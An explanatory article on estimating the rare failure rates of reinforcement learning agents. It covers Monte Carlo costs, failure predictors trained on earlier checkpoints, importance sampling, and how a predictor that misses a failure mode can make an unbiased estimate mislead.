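# Predicting the rare failures of a reinforcement learning agent from the failures of other agents

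## Why rare failures are hard to count

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an *agent*, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its *environment*, such as a driving simulator or a real road, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens next. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network. Engineers train and test the agent in *episodes*, single runs from a starting situation (the *initial condition*) to some end point, such as one drive along one track. They also save copies of the agent, called *checkpoints*, during training.

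Anyone who wants to put a reinforcement learning agent in charge of a vehicle or a robot needs to know how often it will fail badly. Running the agent many times and counting its failures works for poor agents, but a good agent fails so rarely that a long series of test runs may contain no failures. The tester then learns little about how often failures occur and nothing about where. In 2018 a group at DeepMind proposed addressing this problem by studying the failures of other agents that fail more often, chiefly earlier checkpoints of the same agent.

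### Failures and failure rates

*ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) uses Frozen Lake, a practice problem from a widely used software library, to try out a method for testing programs that behave randomly. The agent must cross a board of ice without falling into a hole, but the ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the direction it chose only one time in three and otherwise slides off to one side. The same agent can start from the same square and cross safely on one run but fall in on the next, so a single run is little evidence of how often it fails.

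The DeepMind paper *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) therefore separates what the tester controls in an episode from what the tester does not. The tester sets the initial condition x, such as the shape of a track or the starting pose of a simulated body. Z stands for everything random, in both the agent and the environment, that the tester can neither see nor set. The outcome c(x, Z) is 1 if the episode ends in a failure and 0 otherwise, so a car that misses the wall by a centimetre scores the same 0 as a car that never leaves the middle of the road.

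In ordinary use, some initial conditions come up more often than others. Write X for an initial condition that comes up at random with the frequencies of the agent's own environment. The failure rate is then

p = E[c(X, Z)],

the average outcome over both sources of chance. Because c takes only the values 0 and 1, this average is simply the probability that a random episode ends in failure.

The overall failure probability p doesn't show how the risk varies between situations. Write f\*(x) for the probability of failure from initial condition x, so that p is the average of f\*(x) over all the situations that occur. An agent with p = 1 in 100,000 might fail once in 100,000 episodes wherever it starts. Or it might be safe except on one track in 10,000, where it crashes one time in ten. A tester who only counts failures over random episodes cannot tell these two agents apart, but one who knew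 which tracks to pick would see the second agent crash after about ten episodes.

Even a very low failure rate matters when a single failure does enough harm. Uesato and colleagues imagine a carmaker for whom one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. A car that causes more than one such accident per 100 million miles would do more harm than good, so the company has to rule out a failure rate that high before selling the car.

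### What counting costs

*Plain Monte Carlo* is the technical name for running the agent on random initial conditions and counting the failures. Take an agent with p = 1 in 100,000. Each run avoids failure with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very nearly e^(−np). A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs this to fall to 0.05:

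(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

(The 3 is rounded from 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20.) For this agent the answer is 299,572 runs. There is a 37% chance that 100,000 runs will miss a one-in-100,000 event, and a 13.5% chance that 200,000 runs will. By the same calculation, the carmaker needs about 300 million failure-free miles for 95% confidence.

Christensen and colleagues automated this calculation for software testers. Their tool requires 299 runs for a permitted failure rate of 1 in 100 and 2,995 runs for 1 in 1,000. They also checked that it works on real agents. On a small Frozen Lake board, one agent exceeded its 100-step limit in about 0.2% of 100,000 runs. A test of up to 2,995 runs caught an overrun in about 99 of 100 attempts.

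The table below shows how the numbers change for p = 1 in 100,000. The last column gives the typical error of the estimated rate as a percentage of the true rate.

| Runs | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 316% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 200,000 | 2 | 13.5% | 71% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 32% |
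| 10,000,000 | 100 | practically nil | 10% |

Suppose an agent completes n runs without a failure. If its failure rate p were above about 3/n, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%, so 3/n is an upper 95% confidence limit on p. After 10,000 runs without a failure, a tester can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the agent fails fewer than about 3 times in 10,000. The agent in the table has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 runs without a failure, and an agent that fails ten times as often has a 37% chance, so the tester can't tell from this result alone which of the two they have.

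If some runs fail, a more general form of the limit applies, called the Clopper-Pearson limit. It is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures in n runs would have a probability of only 5%. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies this limit to reinforcement learning policies and certifies a policy only if the limit is no higher than a maximum chosen by the user. If that maximum is 5%, 59 runs without a failure are enough at 95% confidence. A maximum of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 runs if none fail, and roughly 474,000 if one does.

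Putting a figure on p costs more than putting a ceiling on it. Each run is a 0 or a 1 with variance p(1 − p), so the average of n runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error,

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

Precision depends on how many failures the tester sees, which is np on average, so more runs help only by producing more failures. An error of 10% takes 100 failures, which for this agent means 10 million runs. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, give the same figure for rare errors in image classifiers and language models. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate that directly measuring a failure rate near 1 in 100,000 takes at least hundreds of thousands of sampled runs, and that the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the failure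 probability.

The error here has to be relative, because an absolute margin can accept an estimate of zero for a rare failure. With a margin of one percentage point, zero is an acceptable estimate for every agent that fails less than once in a hundred episodes.

The better an agent is, the harder its failure rate is to measure, as Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues point out in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. They compared two agents that drive a simulated racing car. The average scores were nearly equal, at 903 and 899, but one agent failed (scored 150 or less) about 2.5 times in 100,000 episodes and the other just under once. The reference figures came from 2 million plain runs, some of which took up to a minute. At a full minute each, that is nearly four years of computing. At those failure rates, 2 million runs contain only about 50 failures for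 one agent and 19 for the other, which leaves relative errors of around 14% and 23%.

### Why a classifier starves on the same data

Predicting rare failures is also hard, because a classifier needs examples of failure. A tester who can't run the agent enough times to count its failures could log some runs, train a classifier on them to estimate f\*(x), and use the remaining test runs on situations where the classifier gives failure a high probability. But a log of 300,000 runs of the agent in the table contains about three failures. A classifier that always predicts "no failure" is right 99.999% of the time. Three counterexamples provide little training signal to change that prediction, let alone to learn which situations are likely to cause failure.

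Uesato and colleagues studied an agent that keeps a simulated human body standing. After about 300,000 episodes of training, it failed roughly once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting enough failures to learn from would have taken far more episodes than training the agent.

The hundreds of thousands of successes in the log do not make up for the shortage of failures. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves this for logistic regression, a simple and common statistical classifier, when events become rarer as the data set grows. The error in the fitted coefficients then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n₁, where n₁ is the number of events, instead of the usual 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. In the limit of large samples, a statistician can discard most of the non-events without losing precision, provided that the remaining ones still far outnumber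 the events. Copying the events to balance the data is popular, but it adds no information and can make the estimates worse.

The theorem does not cover neural networks, but a more flexible model would probably need at least as many failures unless it were given information from another source. A rule of thumb in regression is to have ten events for each variable. Describing a track in the DeepMind driving experiments takes twelve numbers, so under this rule the tester would need 120 failures, or about 12 million episodes at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which is already enough to estimate the failure rate by counting failures.

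Engineers who study structural collapse have long used methods that approach a rare event in stages. They find the worst tenth of situations, then the worst tenth of those, and after five rounds they reach 1 in 100,000. Wang and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly 100,000 runs instead of 10 million. But these methods need a graded measure of how close each run came to disaster. If the only record is whether each run failed, there is no worst tenth to find, which is why Uesato and colleagues set such methods aside.

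### Borrowing failures from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues trained the classifier on agents that fail more often than the one being tested, which they called a *continuation approach*. The agent under test is the *target agent*, and the agents whose failures supply the training data are the *source agents*. In the simplest case, the source agents are earlier checkpoints of the target. The resulting *failure predictor* estimates the probability of failure from the initial condition, either alone or together with a description of the agent, such as how far its training had progressed. If a useful predictor needs 1,000 failures, a target agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes would take 100 million episodes to produce them, while a checkpoint that fails once in 100 would take 100,000. The checkpoint's episodes have usually been run already during training, so the tester only has to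 keep the records. The approach assumes that the source agents fail in situations related to those in which the target fails. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a summary for general readers, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) reported that the approach could detect in minutes failures that would otherwise have taken days to uncover.

The predictor can be used for *failure search* or *rate estimation*. In failure search, the tester chooses initial conditions freely and stops at the first failure. Engineers can then study that failure to see what went wrong, or put the situation back into training. The natural measure of efficiency is the expected number of episodes needed to find a failure, which is 1/p for plain Monte Carlo, where p is the probability that an episode ends in failure. In rate estimation, the tester wants to know p itself. Uesato and colleagues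 require the estimate to fall between p/ρ and ρp with some high probability. Their main experiments set ρ to 3, so an estimate is good enough if it is within a factor of three of p.

People who test autonomous systems have for some time distinguished finding a failure from estimating how often failures happen. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats these as separate problems, and the search for the most likely failure as a third. Sinha and colleagues argue that it is trivial to show that a car in city traffic can fail, so the frequency of failures is what is worth knowing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, and warns that finding an input that triggers a failure does not establish how often that failure happens.

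A predictor that helps a tester find failures quickly can still lead to a poor estimate of how often they occur. Suppose the agent with p = 1 in 100,000 has two *failure modes*, or groups of failures with a common cause: 20% of its failures happen on sharp bends and 80% on long straights where it picks up too much speed. Its earlier checkpoints often crashed on bends but drove too slowly to crash on straights. A predictor trained on them will send the tester to sharp bends, where the tester will soon find a crash. But if the tests never include a fast straight, the tester will estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 500,000, which is five times too low. Importance sampling, the standard technique for such estimates, corrects for testing some situations more often than they occur, but it cannot correct for situations that were never tested. Estimation therefore needs *coverage*, which means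 that the tests reach every failure mode of the target agent, including any that the source agents never showed.

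## How a failure predictor is used, and what its errors do

A learned failure predictor f only approximates the true failure probability f\*, and the same error can be harmless in failure search but serious in rate estimation. A hypothetical agent with two failure modes makes the effects of such errors easy to calculate. One situation in 1,000 belongs to region A, where the agent fails 5% of the time. One in 10,000 belongs to region B, where it fails half the time. It never fails elsewhere. Each region adds 0.00005 to the failure rate (0.001 × 0.05 for A, 0.0001 × 0.5 for B), so the total failure rate p is 0.0001 and each region accounts for half of all failures.

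### Searching for one failure

A tester who knew f\* exactly would run the agent repeatedly in the situation where f\* is highest. No other situation is more likely to produce a failure, so no other plan finds one in fewer runs on average. In the example, the tester would pick any situation in B and would need two runs on average, compared with 10,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

With a learned f, this plan has two weaknesses. The highest point of f may be hard to find, and the agent may be perfectly safe there, in which case the tester would repeat a harmless test for ever. Uesato and colleagues therefore choose from random batches:

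1. Draw n initial conditions at random, with the frequencies of the agent's own environment.
2. Compute f for each and keep the one with the highest value.
3. Run the agent on it.
4. Stop if the agent fails. Otherwise go back to step 1 and draw a new batch.

Step 3 uses the most resources because it is the only step that runs the agent. The batch size n controls how selective the search is. With n = 1, the search is plain Monte Carlo, and as n grows, it comes closer to always testing the highest point of f. If f is perfect in the two-region example, about one in ten batches of 1,000 contains a situation from B, and the search takes 13 runs on average. With batches of 10,000, it takes three.

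A predictor can miss some failures and still speed up testing. Suppose f is correct in A but gives B the same tiny value as the safe situations. Nearly every batch of 10,000 contains a situation from A, so the tester runs the agent on it each time and sees a failure after about 20 runs. That is 500 times faster than plain Monte Carlo, even though f misses half of the agent's failures.

False alarms do more damage. Suppose there is also a region C that makes up 1% of situations, where f is 0.9 but the agent never fails, and f is correct everywhere else. Almost every batch of 1,000 now contains a situation from C, which has a higher f than anything from A or B. The search takes about 300,000 runs on average, 30 times as many as random testing, because the algorithm does not lower f after the agent passes a test. With batches of 100, more than a third contain nothing from C, and the average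 falls to about 280 runs. Uesato and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a large n makes more use of the predictor, while a small n spreads the tests over more of the possible situations and gives some protection against errors in f.

### Estimating the failure rate

The failures that a search turns up say little about p, because the tester went looking for them. Importance sampling makes it possible to look for failures and still estimate their frequency. The tester draws initial conditions from a proposal distribution q instead of the environment's own distribution, here written p_X, and gives each run the weight

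w(x) = p_X(x) / q(x).

If the proposal picks a situation x 100 times as often as it occurs, a failure there gets a weight w(x) of one hundredth. The estimate of the failure probability p is the average of w(x) × c over all the runs, where c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Uesato and colleagues use a proposal proportional to f(x)^α p_X(x), where α is a positive number that the tester chooses, normally 1/2. They draw from it by *rejection sampling*, which means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and discarding some of the draws:

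1. Draw an initial condition x at random from the environment's distribution.
2. Accept it with probability f(x)^α. If it is not accepted, go back to step 1.
3. Run the agent on the accepted situation. If it fails, add 1/f(x)^α to a running total S.
4. Repeat until the agent has completed T runs.
5. Draw a large number of new situations, without running the agent on them, and compute the average of f(x)^α. Call this average K.
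6. Report K × S / T as the estimate of p.

The chance of drawing x and then accepting it is p_X(x) f(x)^α, and K is the chance of accepting a random draw. So the accepted situations follow the distribution q(x) = f(x)^α p_X(x) / K, and the weight p_X/q is K/f(x)^α. Steps 3 and 6 apply that weight in two parts. Owen's lecture slides on importance sampling, *Monte Carlo* (2018), point out that rejection sampling generally needs a known upper limit on the ratio between the two distributions. Here the limit is already known because f(x)^α is never more than 1.

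With a perfect predictor and α = 1/2, the tester in the example accepts situations from A with probability 0.224 (the square root of 0.05), situations from B with probability 0.707, and no others. Out of 85 runs, about 65 take place in A and 20 in B. Suppose the agent fails three times in A and ten times in B, close to the expected numbers. Then S is 3/0.224 + 10/0.707, or about 27.6. K is 0.000294, so the estimate is 0.000294 × 27.6 / 85 = 0.000095, close to the true rate of 0.0001.

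Those 85 runs require discarding about 3,400 draws for each accepted situation. Step 5 needs even more draws in total, about 460,000, to reduce the standard error of K to 5%. The method assumes that drawing a situation and computing f use almost no resources compared with running the agent.

### Why the best proposal uses a square root

When the initial condition determines the outcome, the best q is proportional to p_X × f\*, which means testing situations in proportion to how often they cause failures. When the same situation can end either way, the best q is proportional to p_X × √f\*.

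To see why, write U for what a single run contributes to the average: w(X) if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. The mean of U is p, so its variance is E[U²] − p², and only E[U²] depends on the proposal. The outcome c is 0 or 1, so c² = c, and averaging over the hidden randomness turns c into f\*(x). Writing E_q for an average over situations drawn from q,

E[U²] = E_q[w(X)² f\*(X)] = E_q[(w(X) √f\*(X))²].

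The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average. Therefore

E[U²] ≥ (E_q[w(X) √f\*(X)])² = (E[√f\*(X)])².

The last average is over situations as they occur in the environment, because the weights cancel the effect of drawing from q. It doesn't depend on the proposal, so no proposal can do better. The two sides are equal only when w(x) √f\*(x) has the same value wherever the agent can fail. Since w = p_X/q, q(x) must then be proportional to √f\*(x) p_X(x).

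Regions A and B cause equally many failures, so a proposal proportional to f\* × p_X would split the runs evenly between them. The square-root proposal puts 76% of the runs in A, because measuring A's 5% failure chance to a given relative precision takes more runs than measuring B's 50% chance.

The saving follows from the *relative variance*, which is the variance of a single run divided by p². *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), a paper on testing safety-critical systems, explains that the number of runs needed for a given relative precision is proportional to the relative variance. For a relative standard error of 30%, the number of runs is the relative variance divided by 0.3², or 0.09. In the example, plain Monte Carlo has a relative variance of 9,999 and needs about 111,000 runs. The square-root proposal has a relative variance of 7.7 and needs about 85 runs, while an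 even split between A and B would need 111.

If outcomes were not random, a perfect predictor would give the exact answer in a single run. Every f\*(x) would be 0 or 1, so the square root would change nothing, and the tester would draw only situations that are certain to fail, each with weight p. According to Cao and Choe (2018), in *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models*, statisticians derived the best proposal for this case in the 1950s, but the version for random outcomes is recent. Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, proved the square-root result for a wider class of problems, including the reliability of wind turbines, and gave a formula for the variance that remains even with the best proposal.

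No tester knows f\*, so every practical method has to estimate it first. Chen and Choe spend part of the budget on an initial batch of runs, fit a regression to the outcomes, and use the fitted curve to choose the remaining runs. For a simple regression model, they show that the initial batch should grow in proportion to n^(2/3), where n is the total number of runs. For the agent in the example, an initial batch of 1,000 runs would usually contain no failures, so the regression would have none to fit. The continuation approach uses failures from weaker agents instead.

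The tester chooses the exponent α, which sets how much the method relies on the predictor's output, f. At α = 0 the method accepts every situation and is plain Monte Carlo. As α rises, the tests concentrate where f is highest. The square-root theorem justifies α = 1/2 only for a perfect predictor. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a larger α may work better if f is too high, and a smaller one if f is too low.

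### Why a poor predictor still gives an unbiased estimate

An estimate is *unbiased* if its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals the true value. Importance sampling has this property even when f is badly wrong. The expected contribution of a single run is the sum, over all situations the proposal can draw, of

q(x) × [p_X(x)/q(x)] × f\*(x) = p_X(x) f\*(x).

The proposal cancels, leaving the chance that x occurs and leads to failure, and adding this up over all situations gives p. If f is too low for some situations, the tester tests them less often, but each failure there has a correspondingly larger weight. Estimating K in step 5 adds no bias either, because the new draws are independent of the test runs and their average is correct in expectation.

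The one condition for this cancellation is that q(x) must be above zero wherever the agent can fail in its own environment, because a situation that the tester never draws cannot receive a weight. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) likewise states that the proposal must be able to produce every failure point that the original distribution can. If f were exactly 0 in region B, the tester would never accept a situation from B, and the estimate would settle at 0.00005 no matter how many runs the tester did.

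*Bounding rare event probabilities in computer experiments* (2011) deals with a method vulnerable to this error. The method uses a fast approximation of a simulator to predict a failure region, then samples only inside that region. The resulting estimate is unbiased only if the region contains every true failure. Otherwise it covers only the failures inside the region, and an upper limit on the failure rate calculated from it is no longer valid.

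Owen recommends meeting the condition by keeping q above zero wherever p_X is. A typical neural network classifier does this automatically, because its last step is usually a sigmoid function, whose output can be very close to 0 but never reaches it. The estimate is then unbiased even if the network has learned nothing about the agent's failures.

### How an unbiased estimate can mislead

A predictor can be right about A and wrong about B, for example if f is 0.05 in A and 0.000001 everywhere else. With α = 1/2, the tester then accepts situations from A with probability 0.224 and all others with probability 0.001. The condition for unbiasedness holds because even situations in B have some chance of acceptance. But situations in A are rare, so only 18% of the accepted tests come from A, and nearly all the rest come from safe situations. About one accepted test in 12,000 comes from B, which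 is slightly less often than B comes up by chance.

In 1,000 runs the tester will see about nine failures, usually all from A, because the chance of seeing even one from B is 4%. Nine failures from A give an estimate of 0.000049, about half the true rate of 0.0001. The standard error calculated from these runs is 0.000016, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.000017 to 0.000081 and excludes the true rate. The tester would report a relative standard error of 33%, but the procedure's actual relative standard error is 248%.

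A failure in B has 224 times the weight of a failure in A, which keeps the estimate correct on average. If 25 testers each did 1,000 runs, about 24 would report roughly half the true rate. The other would probably see a single failure in B and report nearly 13 times the true rate. Their average would be close to p, but a carmaker with one set of test results gets only one of the 25 reports. The tester with the high figure might also be tempted to discard the failure in B as an outlier, which would bias the method.

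In *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, Choi and Glynn (2025) studied this problem mathematically for rare events whose probability shrinks towards zero. With a poorly chosen proposal and too few runs, the tester either sees no failures or estimates the probability of a smaller event contained in the event of interest. Here the smaller event is "the agent fails in region A". Choi and Glynn stress that the sample variance can still look well behaved, because the tester has seen many failures with moderate weights and none with huge weights.

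In an example from Owen, two random numbers count as a failure if either exceeds 6, which gives two equally likely failure regions. A popular adaptive method, which keeps moving the proposal towards the failures it has already found, converged on one region and underestimated the failure probability by about half. The method worked well when a failure required both numbers to exceed 6, which left only one region to find.

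More runs eventually correct the estimate, but with this predictor the tester needs about 73,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure in B, compared with about 60,000 for plain Monte Carlo. An estimate of half of p is also well within the factor-of-three tolerance that Uesato and colleagues allow. If the remaining failures were measured perfectly, the estimate would fall outside that tolerance only if the missing failure mode accounted for more than two-thirds of all failures.

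### Why the usual checks miss the problem

The sample variance, the obvious check on an estimate, is computed from the same runs as the estimate. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that the variance of an importance sampling estimate is usually harder to approximate than the quantity being estimated. L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues point out in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* that a method can meet the standard definitions of efficiency and still give an unreliable estimate of its own variance.

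Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, go further and call the variance check fundamentally flawed. They prove that, for any tolerance the tester chooses, the estimate will very probably pass the check within a number of runs that is the same for every problem. Since some problems need far more runs than others, the check can't be trusted. The number in the proof is around 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem is only an argument in principle. But they also give a numerical example in which the estimated error stayed fairly small over a million draws while the actual error was large.

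Another common check is the *effective sample size*, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, so it equals N if all N weights are equal and is about 1 if one weight is far larger than the rest. It is good at detecting an imbalance that has already appeared in the sample. When Owen used a crude proposal to estimate the chance that a software project would overrun badly, 10,000 runs had an effective sample size of only 4.9, and one run had 43% of the total weight. But in the two-region example, a typical set of 1,000 runs has an effective sample size of about 820. The calculation uses the weights of all the runs, whether or not the agent failed, and about 820 of them were in safe situations and have equal weights. A run in B would have that same weight, so even a failure there would leave the effective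 sample size almost unchanged.

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose checking what share of the total weight the largest single weight holds, and treating a small share, such as 1%, as a sign that there have been enough runs. The typical set of runs in the example passes this check too, with a share of about 0.1%. They also construct a case that defeats the check. A proposal draws evenly from many points, but one of those points holds just over half of the probability the tester wants to measure. Until that point is drawn, every weight is exactly 1/2, so the tester's estimate is half the true value and the sample variance is zero.

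Chatterjee and Diaconis derive the number of runs needed for a rare event, but calculating it requires already knowing how failures are distributed in the real environment. The calculation uses a ratio for each kind of failure, which is its share of all real failures divided by the chance that a single test run produces it. The required number is roughly the geometric mean of these ratios, weighted by how common each kind is. (The logarithm of this mean is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.) In the example, the ratio is about 55 for failures in A and 12,000 for failures in B. The geometric mean is roughly 800, yet 1,000 runs usually miss B completely. This is consistent with their theorem, which gives a sharp answer only when the logarithms of the ratios lie close to their average, and here they lie far apart. Any rule based on an average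 is unreliable when there are two separate failure modes and the predictor almost entirely misses one of them.

### The cost of overestimates and underestimates

An error that multiplies f by the same factor everywhere does no harm. If f is ten times too high in every situation, every f(x)^α rises by the same factor, so the accepted situations have the same distribution as before, and K cancels the change in the weights. The order of situations in a search doesn't change either. The results depend on how f ranks situations and on the ratios between its values. The table shows how many runs the two-region example needs for a true relative standard error of 30% when f is wrong in various ways. Plain Monte Carlo needs 111,000 runs.

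| Error in f | α = 1/4 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 85 | 111 |
| 100 times too low in B (0.005) | 152 | 227 | 606 |
| 0.01 in a harmless 1% of situations | 672 | 412 | 233 |
| 0.9 in a harmless 1% of situations | 1,900 | 3,200 | 11,000 |
| 0.000001 everywhere outside A | 60,000 | 68,000 | 2.8 million |

When the predictor f overestimates the risk of failure, the tester wastes runs. If f is 0.9 in 1% of situations that are actually harmless, 97% of the tests at α = 1/2 are uninformative, and the number of runs needed rises from 85 to 3,200. But the remaining 3% reach A and B in the right proportions, so the tester sees failures from both regions, and the standard error calculated from the runs is a reasonable estimate of the true one. In failure search with batches of 1,000, the same overestimate made the search slower than random testing.

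Underestimates do limited harm as long as f in B stays above its value for safe situations. Even if f in B is 100 times too low, the tester then needs 227 runs instead of 85. The harm is serious when f is the same in B as in safe situations, as in the last row, and the tester cannot tell from the results that anything is wrong. Yet a failure search with that same predictor took only about 20 runs.

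The advice to raise α when f is too high and lower it when f is too low works for the mild errors in the second and third rows. It fails for the strong false alarm, where a higher α puts even more tests in the harmless region. No value of α can correct the estimate in the last row, because f gives B and the safe situations the same value, and raising both to the same power leaves them equal. Lowering α only brings the method closer to plain Monte Carlo. Raising it to 1 makes the wrong estimate more convincing, because 1,000 runs produce about 49 failures, practically all from A, and the calculated relative error drops to about 14%, while the chance of seeing a failure in B is one in a thousand.

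Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underestimates failure probabilities, the estimated failure rate can be too low. They expect overestimates to be more common, since a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overstates how often the finished agent fails. They also designed the predictor for their humanoid agent to give higher failure probabilities to situations unlike any in its training data. Both tendencies help, but neither rules out the error in the last row. B is a problem only because f is too low there compared with A, and overestimating everywhere raises f in A and in the safe situations as well as in B. Giving unfamiliar situations higher probabilities doesn't help if the weaker agents often handled situations like those in B safely.

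## What the agents must have in common

A predictor trained on weaker agents may assign a low failure probability to a situation that is dangerous for the target agent, because the weaker agents were safe there. More data from the weaker agents would not correct this, because the predictor is already right about them. The continuation approach therefore depends on how the target agent's failures relate to those of the weaker agents.

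Let f\*(x, θ) be the true probability that agent θ fails from initial condition x. The table lists three possible relations between agents, from the strongest assumption to the weakest. The last two columns show what a tester who knows the source agents' failure probabilities exactly would gain from each relation.

| Assumption | Meaning | Failure search | Rate estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product form | f\*(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ) | As fast as with a perfect predictor | As efficient as with a perfect predictor |
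| Shared ranking | If x is riskier than y for one agent, it is riskier for all of them | As fast as with a perfect predictor | Unbiased, but may need very many runs |
| Shared failure modes | Wherever the target agent can fail, some source agent can fail too | Can reach every failure mode, at an unknown speed | Can reach every failure mode, at an unknown cost |

### The product form

In the product form, g(x) depends only on the situation and h(θ) only on the agent. If a sharp bend is ten times as dangerous as a gentle one for an early checkpoint, it is also ten times as dangerous for the finished agent, even though the finished agent crashes far less often on both.

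Uesato and colleagues use this form to explain why a tester can learn faster from weaker agents. Suppose a source agent fails r times as often as the target agent, so that the ratio of their values of h is r. If learning g to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of failures, the tester needs, on average, 1/r as many episodes from the source agent as from the target agent.

The target agent's h is hard to learn because that requires failures of the target agent. But an error in h doesn't harm search or rate estimation, because it multiplies f by the same factor in every situation. If h is 100 times too low and α is 1/2, the tester accepts a tenth as many situations and has to draw ten times as many for each test, but the number of agent runs stays the same.

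An exact product form also limits how much more often the source agent can fail than the target agent, because no probability can exceed 1. The two-region agent from the previous section fails half the time in region B, so an agent with the same g can fail at most twice as often. A source agent that fails 1,000 times as often is possible only if the target agent fails at most once in 1,000 runs in every situation. Finding a failure of that target agent would take at least 1,000 runs on average, even with a perfect predictor. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the strict product form does not hold in practice and use it only as an illustration.

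### The Rasch model and agents that fail too often

Exam designers have a similar problem when they want to measure how hard a question is from the answers of people with different abilities. Item response theory, the branch of statistics that deals with this, models the chance of a correct answer as a function of both the person and the question. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the *logit* of that chance is the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. For failures the signs are reversed:

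logit f\*(x, θ) = d(x) − b(θ),

where d(x) is the difficulty of the situation and b(θ) is the ability of the agent.

Georg Rasch pointed out that models like his let an analyst separate the parameters of the people from those of the test items. The continuation approach relies on the same separation when a tester learns the difficulty of situations from one group of agents and applies it to another.

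The product form is what remains of the Rasch model when failures are rare. Write u for the odds of failure, which under the Rasch model are e^(d(x)) × e^(−b(θ)). The probability of failure is

f\*(x, θ) = u / (1 + u).

If u is small, the denominator is close to 1 and f\* is close to u, which is the product of one factor for the situation and one for the agent. The odds are only 1% higher than the probability when the failure probability is 1%, but they are twice the probability when it is 50%.

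Tjur (1980), in *A Connection Between Rasch's Item Analysis Model and a Multiplicative Poisson Model*, wrote the Rasch model this way, with a product in the numerator and one plus the same product in the denominator. Rasch also developed the Poisson model in the title, and used it for children's mistakes in reading aloud. Jansen (1986) describes the expected number of mistakes as depending on the ratio between a quantity for the child's ability and one for the text's difficulty. A count of mistakes has no upper limit, so the product form can hold for weak readers as well as strong ones. A single test run can fail only once, and the denominator 1 + u keeps its failure probability below 1.

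Because of this ceiling, a very weak agent is a poor guide to which situations are hardest. The next table applies the Rasch model to the two-region agent, which now also fails once in a million runs in ordinary situations. Region A still makes up one situation in 1,000 and region B one in 10,000.

| Agent | Ordinary situations | Region A | Region B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target agent | 0.0001% | 5% | 50% | 0.0101% |
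| Odds of failure 100 times higher | 0.01% | 84% | 99% | 0.10% |
| Odds of failure 10,000 times higher | 0.99% | 99.8% | 99.99% | 1.1% |

Region B is ten times as dangerous as region A for the target agent, but the two are almost equally dangerous for the weakest agent. In 1,000 runs in each region, the weakest agent would succeed about twice in A and probably never in B, too few successes to show which region is worse. Ordinary situations cause 90% of the weakest agent's failures but only 1% of the target agent's.

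A tester who knew the weakest agent's probabilities exactly and used them as the predictor (with α = 1/2) would need about 12,000 runs to estimate the target agent's failure rate with a relative standard error of 30%. The tester would need 2,400 runs with the middle agent's probabilities, 1,800 with the target agent's own, and 110,000 with plain Monte Carlo. So if the Rasch model holds, even a very weak source agent can save many runs, but one closer to the target saves more. Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on the last 150,000 episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid, leaving out the beginning of training, when their agents failed very often.

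If the Rasch model were exactly right, the tester could undo the flattening by subtracting the difference in ability between the two agents from the predictor's logit. But unlike an error in h, an error in that difference would not cancel out. It would change the ratios between the situations' failure probabilities, though not their ranking.

### When agents share only a ranking

Situations can rank in the same order of danger for different agents, even if how much more dangerous one situation is than another varies between agents. A shared order is enough for failure search, which doesn't use the size of the differences.

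Rate estimation does depend on the ratios. The original two-region agent fails 5% of the time in A, half the time in B and never elsewhere. Suppose the source agents also fail half the time in B, but only twice in a million runs in A and once in a million elsewhere. Their failure rates put the three groups of situations in the same order as the target agent's, and a search with batches of 10,000 takes three runs on average, the same as with a perfect predictor. But estimating the failure rate to within a relative standard error of 30% takes about 42,000 runs, compared with 85 for a perfect predictor. In a test of 1,000 runs, the tester would see about 33 failures, and there is a 94% chance that all of them would come from B. The estimate would then be about half the true rate.

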